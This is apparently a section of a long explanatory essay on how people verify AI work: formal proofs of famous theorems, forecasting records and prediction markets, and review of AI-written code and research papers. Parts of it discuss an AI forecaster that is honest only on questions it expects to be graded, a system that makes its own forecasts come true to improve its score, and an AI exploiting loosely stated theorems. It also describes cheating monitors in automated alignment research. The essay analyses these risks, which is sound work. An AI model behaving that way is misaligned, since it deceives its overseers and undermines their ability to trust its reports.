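A rival proof shows how much longer the traditional method takes. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. The draft is more than 900 pages long, and mathematicians were still working through it in late November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Masullo himself said the manuscript was far from ready, thezvi reports in *Claude and Levent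 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

People can check an AI's proof by reading it if it is short and clear enough. In May 2026 mathematicians published an exposition of a counterexample to Paul Erdős's conjecture about unit distances in the plane. The problem is to place n points so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points, for example, has 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that even in the best arrangements, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. The counterexample needed a proof because the conjecture concerns what happens as n increases without limit, so no single arrangement could refute it. The exposition explains why the counterexample works, which the mathematicians would not have learned from a proof-checking program's confirmation that the proof was valid.

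People and machines sometimes divide the work of verification. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new result about the zeta function, though not a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied the result to understand it and relate it to earlier research, while another employee worked with Claude on a formal proof. That proof passed a check by the standard tool for comparing a theorem with its intended statement. Because Alpöge and Furman worked for Anthropic, the formal proof gave outsiders better assurance that the result was correct than their study did.

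A formal proof doesn't settle whether someone has solved the problem people had in mind. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, for example by giving an infinite speed. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted that OpenAI had formulated its results fully in Lean. But Hindustan Times says the result is for a "forced version" of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. A kernel can confirm a theorem about a fluid with such a force, but people have to decide how much that tells them about a fluid without one. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result.

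In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, only some of them with formal proofs. People still have to check the rest. At one week per manuscript, a single referee would need almost 14 years to read all 722. Experts would probably read the ones on famous problems and leave many of the others unchecked. A formal proof lets someone confirm an obscure result without waiting for a specialist to take an interest in it.

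### From writing proofs to choosing statements

The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that AI has moved the bottleneck in mathematics from having ideas to verifying them. His claim fits the manuscripts that lack formal proofs, but it fits the Riemann hypothesis less well, because confirming that argument took about a day once Claude and Alpöge had written it in Lean.

For most of the history of formal proof, the hard part was writing it. The mathematician Floris van Doorn told Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a one-page textbook proof took days or even weeks, even when Lean already had all the concepts. By September 2026 Claude could formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days with only occasional high-level guidance from people, a task mathematicians had expected to take years. Andrew Wiles's original proof is 129 pages long, and he and Richard Taylor had spent a year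 repairing a gap that reviewers found in it. The formal version has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, according to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*.

If AI systems can write formal proofs this fast, the remaining human work depends mostly on how many statements people have to check. A whole library therefore needs far more careful reading than one famous theorem. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that the company AxiomMath used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The original has about 7,654 pages. If comparing the definitions and theorems on each page with the Lean version took ten minutes, the whole job would take one person about eight months. A mistaken definition in a library would also matter more than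 one inside a single proof, because other people will use it in their own statements.

Research questions are often harder to state exactly than textbook theorems. According to a paper quoted on Lean Zulip (2026), a forum for Lean users, many open problems in one collection are easy to misinterpret, so an expert still has to judge whether a formally verified proof answers the intended question. An AI system could exploit a loose statement without anybody noticing. It could also prove true theorems that nobody has a reason to care about, and a kernel would accept them.

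Many mathematicians would say that their work has aims beyond establishing which theorems are true. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* holds that mathematics also produces "understanding, clarity, and judgment" among the people who practise it. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If nobody can follow the solution, mathematicians don't gain those new ideas. James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

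This is a good reason to want explanations, but an unexplained proof is still useful. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The theorems that assume it only for Dirichlet L-functions now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone understands the new proof. Buzzard observed that AI-written formal proofs had become "robust enough to be built upon", so later proofs can also use results that no person has read.

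On 29 November, nine days after the Riemann proof was announced, AxiomMath said it had extended the proof's method to further zeta functions. An independent check found that the code compiled but relied on three additional axioms, which stand for theorems in the published literature. According to Root.cz, people still had to confirm that each axiom matched its theorem. AxiomMath's extension had to wait for this check, but not for people to understand the original proof. Machines can check correctness at a scale no group of referees could match, while people still spend their time on what the statements mean and why the results are true.

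## Forecasting records and prediction markets as tests of AI judgment

Forecasts are attractive tests of AI systems because a person can check them against events without understanding the subject or following the forecaster's reasoning. Anybody who follows the news will know in July whether two countries signed a ceasefire by June, though no proof-checking program could have determined this in advance. Volume doesn't limit the checking either, since a computer can compare a million forecasts with a million results. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform that runs such tests, points out that a system also can't have memorised the answers in training, because nobody knows them yet.

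People could use superhuman advice without verifying each piece if a good forecasting record were enough to justify trust in claims that nobody can check, such as those about the effects of a thirty-year plan. That would remove much of the bottleneck. Whether a record can justify that trust depends on how much it shows about the forecaster.

### Scoring a probability

One dry day doesn't show that a 70 per cent forecast of rain was wrong, so forecasters are usually graded on their average score over many forecasts. The Brier score for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50 per cent forecast always scores 0.25.

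The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best score in expectation by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q, her expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't affect the last term, and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p. If she believes 70 per cent and says so, she expects a score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 if she says 50 per cent and 0.30 if she says 100 per cent.

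If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster who believed an event was 70 per cent likely would do better to exaggerate. Her average penalty would be 0.42 if she reported 70 per cent and 0.30 if she claimed certainty. Training an AI system on that score would teach it to overstate its confidence.

### How long a record has to be

Suppose a market gives each of a series of events a 50 per cent chance, and an AI system rightly says 60 per cent every time. The market scores 0.25 whatever happens. The system scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, so it beats the market by 0.09 six times in ten and loses by 0.11 four times in ten. Its average gain per question is:

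0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01

The gain on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.098, nearly ten times the average gain of 0.01. Over n questions, the standard error of the average is 0.098/√n. Statisticians commonly want a result at least two standard errors from zero before they rule out luck. The expected gain meets that threshold at (2 × 0.098 / 0.01)², or roughly 380 questions. Even then, the system would miss the threshold about half the time, because about half of all results fall below the expected one. It would need about 770 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

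The questions also have to be independent. Forty questions about the course of one war could all depend on the outcome of a single battle, and a forecaster who guessed that outcome correctly would seem to have been right forty times.

The system can answer 380 questions today and have its result next week if the events are a week away. If they are ten years away, nobody can grade today's answers for ten years. By then, the developers would have replaced the system many times, and a slow takeoff might already have ended. Ten-year questions are also less likely to be independent, since a major war or a breakthrough in AI would affect most of them.

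A superhuman forecaster might have a bigger advantage over the market. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander guesses that if a market stands at 50 per cent and the event happens, the best possible AI would have said between 54 and 62 per cent on average. This edge is larger than it looks, because a forecaster who rightly says 60 per cent on half the questions and 40 per cent on the rest averages only 52 per cent on the events that happen. If the best possible AI always differed from the market by the same amount, Alexander's figures would imply that it needed between about 50 and 180 questions to demonstrate its advantage.

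Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because too much depends on chance. If they are right, any advantage AI has will be small, and detecting it will take more forecasting questions.

Developers can avoid the wait by testing a system on past events, with its information cut off before they happened. But later information can leak in, for example through an old web page that someone edited after an election. Several papers have used such tests to claim that AI beats the best human forecasters, but *AI forecasting in 2026* describes their results as untrustworthy because many of the papers acknowledge leaks.

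### AI against the best human forecasters

People with the best forecasting records are known as superforecasters. Metaculus employs some of the strongest as Pro Forecasters and compares a team of ten with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. For the early 2026 comparison, Metaculus used 99 questions that both teams had answered, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and hid the Pros' answers from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's average score against the Pros, shown in the table. A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

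| Season | Bot team's score | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots have clearly improved since 2025, but the last two results don't prove that the teams are equal. The spring result is compatible with a real lead of almost five points for the Pros or more than two for the bots. At 99 a season, Metaculus would need nearly four seasons to collect 380 questions, and the bots would change in the meantime. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

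On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth in the seasonal forecasting contest, which is open to people and bots, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he built the winner in less than 150 hours. It beat the bots of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15 per cent chance of winning that season.

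The Cup is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros. It has hundreds of entrants and only about fifty questions, so the winner is probably lucky as well as good. Only two of the ten leading people from the spring were in the top ten midway through the summer, and one bot from Preseen, the startup whose AI had come third in the spring, was 40th. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares Cup placings to exhibition results in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

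Another test, ForecastBench, produced a similar result but has a more serious problem. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. The institute acknowledged that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the comparison depended on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the people who made those forecasts had worked largely alone and hardly updated them, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams.

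The bigger problem is that ForecastBench takes half its questions from prediction platforms and shows contestants a recent market price for each of those. A system can therefore score well by repeating other people's forecasts. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting the market price as the forecast would have scored about 70.9 on ForecastBench, where always saying 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 when they were not shown the price and 68.1 when they were, so they would have done better to copy it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries. The superforecasters and Cassi's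 system came closest to a significant improvement on the price, but the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 market questions.

Copying market prices matters a great deal when forecasts are used to test an AI system's judgment, because the system will have no price to copy on questions that no crowd has considered. It would matter less if people only wanted accurate forecasts.

### Trading profits

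Trading profits can show whether an AI's forecasts improve on the market price, which ForecastBench can miss, because a trader can't profit by copying that price. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, says he used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. FutureSearch, another forecasting startup, reported a gain of 6 per cent between June and September on a Kalshi portfolio that began at $100,000. Both results are self-reported, and both firms sell forecasts.

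Profits can understate skill because a trader can win only as much as others are willing to bet. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs 50 cents, and a system correctly puts the chance at 60 per cent. If only $500 worth of contracts is for sale at that price, the system can expect to make $100, however important the question is. Alexander asked Summer whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, to around $200 billion. Summer said no, because his AI had already taken the easiest profits and others had begun to compete for what was left.

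Profits can also overstate an AI system's judgment. A system can look for mistaken prices in hundreds of markets a week, while a person might spend hours on one. The system could therefore earn more through speed, even if the person has better judgment. Some traders also make money by exploiting loosely worded rules about what counts as a win, which takes careful reading but no forecasting skill.

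The gain could also be luck. Going from $35 to $1.9 million takes nearly sixteen doublings. If 65,536 people each staked everything on sixteen fair coin tosses in a row, we would expect one of them to win every time, and that person would get the publicity. Hundreds of small winning bets would be far better evidence of skill than sixteen large ones, but both could produce the same final total. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to see every bet the firm had made, including those in accounts that lost money.

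Market prices may also become less useful as a benchmark for human forecasting. Preseen's other co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Beating the market would then mean beating other AI systems. If those systems shared a mistake about next month, people would soon find out, but a shared mistake about 2050 could go undetected for decades.

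### The case for trusting a good record

Forecasting seems to draw on general skills. A good forecaster finds the relevant evidence, works out how often similar things have happened before, and adjusts for what is different this time. A system that has done this well for elections, oil prices and epidemics would probably also do it well for questions whose answers nobody can grade.

A record also shows whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten, and so on for other probabilities. A reader then knows how seriously to take a 10 per cent warning, even if she can't follow the reasons for it.

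Alexander tried this by asking whether a new research project would halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040, which won't be known for years. FutureSearch's system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7 per cent. Preseen's system put it at 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster put it at 5 to 10 per cent. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it would be more so if the systems were independent. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies usually build them from the same few leading AI models, with extra software to guide the research.

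Long-range AI forecasts will become common because they are so cheap. A human equivalent can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. People will be able to get thousands of forecasts they could never have afforded before, but they will have no quick way to find out which are wrong.

### Different questions and longer horizons

Most tests measure how well AI systems predict whether something will happen, while people making decisions usually want to know what would happen if they acted. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.

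A correct answer to a conditional question can still mislead people about causes. Voters may turn to the opposition because the economy is bad, and it may stay bad after the election. A forecaster would then be right to expect a weak economy if the opposition wins, although its victory would not be the cause. The outcome can't show whether a causal claim is right, because nobody sees what would have happened if the other side had won. Researchers at the institute are trying to avoid this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. That can show whether a system understands causes in the game, and they hope what they learn will also apply to politics.

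Records may transfer poorly to specialist subjects too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together superforecasters and experts on threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done equally well, despite the superforecasters' better general record.

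Forecasters have been especially bad at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. That November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. A calibrated forecaster should be wrong in about one in twenty such cases, so one miss proves little. But forecasters had underestimated AI progress year after year, and these errors may all come from the same mistaken assumption. If so, a system with an excellent record of forecasting elections could still forecast a takeoff poorly.

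Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, called excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-range questions. Even the best forecasters become less accurate the further ahead they predict. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an edge over AI when forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

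As in the experiments on easy-to-hard generalisation, researchers could compare a system's accuracy at one week, one month and one year, then extrapolate to longer periods. But one year of results can't show whether the system understands changes that take twenty years.

### Forecasts that change what happens

The argument that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, but a trusted AI system's forecasts often would. Suppose the system gives a bank a 10 per cent chance of failing. Depositors stay calm, and the chance really is 10 per cent. Had the forecast been 99 per cent, they would have rushed to withdraw their money, and the chance would have become 99 per cent.

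Both forecasts are calibrated, but the first has an expected Brier score of 0.09 and the second about 0.01. Lower scores are better, and a calibrated forecast scores best when the outcome is nearly certain. A system optimizing only for its score would therefore announce the failure and so bring it about. Its record would improve, and nobody could tell from the record whether it had foreseen the failure or caused it.

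This problem grows as people come to trust the forecaster. Few depositors would react to an unknown forecaster, so early tests would show little sign of the problem. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping test forecasts private until the event is over, but a forecast is useful only if someone sees it.

### Accurate where somebody is checking

Factoring a large number shows that a system can do a hard computation, but not whether it is honest. A forecasting record gives a little more information about honesty, because to score well over hundreds of questions, a system has to have accurate beliefs and report them, at least on the questions it expects someone to grade.

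Carlsmith's worry about physics problems applies here too, because a system might be honest only on questions that people can grade. If it can recognise those questions, it will earn the same record as an equally able system that always reports its beliefs, and no number of graded forecasts could distinguish the two. Recognising them may be easy, since a question about next month's inflation has a date and a published answer, unlike a question about whether a safety plan covers every danger.

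Alexander argues that we needn't worry much about present systems because an AI forecaster isn't after its user's money, whereas traders in prediction markets may try to take advantage of other people. This is plausible for a commercial product answering questions about colds, but less reassuring when the question is whether to give an AI system more power. The system may have a stake in that answer, and we can't tell whether it does from its forecasts about oil prices.

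People could make graded questions harder to recognise, for example by mixing questions about experiments that nobody has run with questions about unpublished experiments whose results the examiners already hold. A system that could not tell the two kinds apart would risk being caught if it lied. Consistency checks would also help a little, because a forecast for 2036 has to fit with the forecasts for earlier years. Neither method would help much with questions that obviously nobody can grade, which include many of those on which people would most want superhuman advice.

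### A forecast that its reader rejected

In July 2026 Alexander asked the two companies' systems how likely it was that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres were doing. FutureSearch's system put the probability at 1 per cent and Preseen's put it at 2.2 per cent. The answers were unwelcome because his movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty. In the same essay, he had worried that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters.

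He kept his hopes anyway. He reasoned that the question was outside what these systems were probably good at, and that AI experts had beaten superforecasters on the future of AI before. He admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his view of the world.

His reasons are good, given how forecasters have done on AI. But people could give a similar reason for rejecting almost any long-range forecast they dislike, since no system has a long record on exactly that kind of question. He could also have accepted the number and still supported the treaty, because a 1 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe may justify it.

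If readers as sympathetic as Alexander set aside forecasts they can't check, superhuman forecasts won't speed up the largest decisions very much, because people will still debate those decisions at their own pace. If readers accept such forecasts because of the AI's record on elections and oil prices, decisions will come faster, but nobody will have verified the advice behind them.

Waiting for the outcome may not settle this disagreement either. Suppose Alexander had put the chance of a treaty at 20 per cent. If the two countries never sign one, he will have given that outcome an 80 per cent chance, and FutureSearch's system will have given it 99 per cent. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible should then think there is about a 55 per cent chance that the system's estimate was the better one. A treaty would be stronger evidence, favouring Alexander's estimate by 20 to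 1, though a forecaster who says 1 per cent should still expect to be surprised once in a hundred times.

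## Reviewing AI-written software and research

Software companies have to decide every day which changes to their programs to accept. Most do this through pull requests, in which a developer proposes changes, colleagues review them, and someone merges them into the main program. Each step leaves a dated record, so researchers can see how checking changed as AI increased the amount of code.

### A company that doubled its output

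In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

At the company studied by He and colleagues, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written. Part of the rise was a company-wide trend, and the study's main estimate is that AI use alone multiplied a developer's monthly pull requests by about 1.46.

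The number of active developers grew too, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which left each with about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
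| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests before the change, the company later had 310. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, the number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, while the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviews with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers.

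If the company had insisted on keeping written comments at the earlier rate of 39 per cent of pull requests, and its reviewers could not have written any more comments than they did, it could have accepted only about 167 pull requests instead of 310. Human review would then have been a bottleneck in the strict sense.

Human review seems to have been a bottleneck for a while. He and his colleagues measured how long merged pull requests took from first commit to merge. The threshold for the slowest tenth climbed through 2025 to about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests that received a written human comment, the threshold rose from 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall threshold fell because the company had started to send more of its changes through AI review and automatic approval, so fewer waited for human review, not because reviewers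 had become faster.

AI-written pull requests also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a merge, and drew about 9 per cent more comments. He et al. compared them with other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones didn't go through more rounds of revision, so rework probably didn't cause the delay, but they may have been more complicated in ways the comparison missed.

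The available measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the week after merging AI-written code, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's software, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. They seem to have been busier in general, not just fixing more bugs.

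This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as He and colleagues conclude, but much weaker evidence that AI review works as well as human review. A high merge rate means little once reviewers are more lenient, and developers can undo or fix only the faults that somebody has noticed. A security hole might go unnoticed for years, and probably for longer when fewer people read the code.

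### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing website GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and followed three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

Developers who had adopted all three generations made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of related changes). They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases (the finished versions that users install). The gap is even wider at the start of the process, where they produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.5 times as many pull requests.

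Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, including the review of pull requests. The largest drop is from 17.3 times as many lines of code to 2.5 times as many pull requests. Review by other developers can't explain that drop, because it usually happens after a pull request is opened. Developers' own checking could explain some of it, if they read what the AI wrote and throw much of it away. AI might also use more lines to do the same job.

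Review by colleagues could explain more of the later drop, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases. But a release can contain any number of changes, so a team that publishes a new version every month could triple the number of improvements in each one without increasing its number of releases.

To interpret the pattern, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. If human effort stays fixed and output from the previous stage grows A-fold, the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

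(θA⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ is roughly the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1 per cent. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. The Cobb–Douglas function described earlier has an elasticity of 1 and no such ceiling, so this estimate supports the economists who expect human work to hold back growth.

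However, human effort in this model includes design decisions and coordination as well as review, and the study does not measure reviewing time separately. The model also assumes that AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it, unless a stage is fully automated. The company in He and colleagues' paper is a counterexample, because it merged and used a great deal of code that no person had reviewed. Its merged pull requests per engineer rose 2.3-fold, so a company willing to automate its reviews can get past the review stage, although this figure does not show whether customers received more than twice as much useful software.

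Some of the gap has nothing to do with review. Demirer and colleagues also examined four places where people download software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people need time to find the good ones, but the data don't show which. Faster review would not give an app more users in either case.

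Review therefore probably explains part of the difference between the 180 per cent increase in commits and the 30 per cent increase in releases, but nobody has shown how much. A better estimate would need records of how long finished code waited for a reviewer, like those of He and colleagues, from companies that also recorded their releases.

### What Anthropic reports about its own work

AI companies are of special interest because their software and research produce the next AI systems. In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

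Anthropic produced all these numbers itself, and it acknowledged using its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. If Claude overestimates its own contribution, the ratings could repeat that error. The company also has commercial reasons to want its product to look capable, although it presented the figures partly as a warning. Two economists writing for METR said AI companies had released a lot of useful data on this subject in the previous six months but could release many more facts.

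It would be most useful to also know how much of the AI's work people check. Anthropic says that people supervise the research Claude leads, but supervision could mean anything from repeating an experiment to glancing at a summary. The share of code that an AI writes doesn't show how much people check either. At He and colleagues' company, AI wrote about 90 per cent of pull requests by the end, and people left written comments on about a fifth. Another company with the same share of AI-written code could have people read every line.

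Writing 80 per cent of the code also doesn't mean doing 80 per cent of the work. The developers in Demirer and colleagues' study produced 17 times as many lines of code, but far less than 17 times as much software.

### Two papers that took days to grade

When AI agents do research, a checker has to judge whether they asked a sensible question and drew the right conclusion, as well as whether the code runs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this on papers that two groups of researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the main question from each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, and separate credit for computing. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they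 would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote everything up. Both papers still failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults.

One question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable because the new data differ from the old. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also found that the paper's contribution overlapped heavily with published work.

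The other question was whether researchers can control an AI model's personality traits by adjusting its internal parameters. The reviewers objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five main traits by hand, had trained on a small dataset without justifying the choice, and had used a possibly circular measure. They also found the writing so dense and hedged that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done.

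An automatic check would miss most of these faults. The code ran and the agent had supplied a script to reproduce its results, but the experiments didn't support the conclusions. A reader could notice this only if they knew which experiments would have been convincing.

The reviewers had that knowledge because they had spent months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because grading in such depth takes experts days. If a review takes two days, one expert can keep up with three agents that each produce a paper every six days. An AI company running hundreds of agents could not find enough people who had already spent months on each question.

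Ordinary peer review takes less time but is much less reliable. In two experiments, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A repeat of the process would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Anyone who can generate papers easily can exploit this inconsistency. If each bad paper has a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, someone who submits twenty has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted, and doesn't have to disclose the rejections.

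AI reviewers might save some of the experts' time. The agents could send their drafts to several AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that was given only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, this copy never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. The agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer that recommended accepting early drafts.

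We can't tell from this whether the AI reviewers were any good. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

Better evidence comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. When AI reviewers raised a point that no human reviewer had raised, it was correct 81.8 per cent of the time, so AI reviewers would be a valuable addition to a panel. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human does. A panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the specific criticisms that a human panel made, which supports Catalini and colleagues' worry that AI checkers share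 blind spots.

Kirgis and colleagues' own experiment has limits. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the main researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail, but the reviewers clearly rejected both and gave specific reasons in their published reviews.

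### Research with a score attached

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked on problems that were much easier to grade. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of misbehaviour for which researchers had already written tests, such as deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one kind at a time for up to 48 hours. They invented training methods, used each one to train a small AI model for about half an hour, and measured how its test scores changed.

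For each test, the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement they had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A training method that raised a model's score from 60 to 70 per cent achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. With two tests, the geometric mean is the square root of the two figures' product, so 40 and 10 per cent give 20 per cent. A method that achieved no improvement on even one test scored zero overall.

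Several other checks made it harder to win by exploiting a test. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Chen and colleagues also kept one test for each kind of misbehaviour secret from the agents, and the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten secret tests. The improvements mostly held up in an audit where another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the benefits did not carry over.

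Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts on each problem, so luck probably contributed to it.

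The agents produced 1,601 methods, each with a short paper explaining it, which was too many for people to check by hand. At half an hour each, just reading the papers would take one person about 20 weeks of full-time work, without repeating any experiments. So Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code before it ran and blocked any that broke the rules, and an AI monitor later searched the records for cheating.

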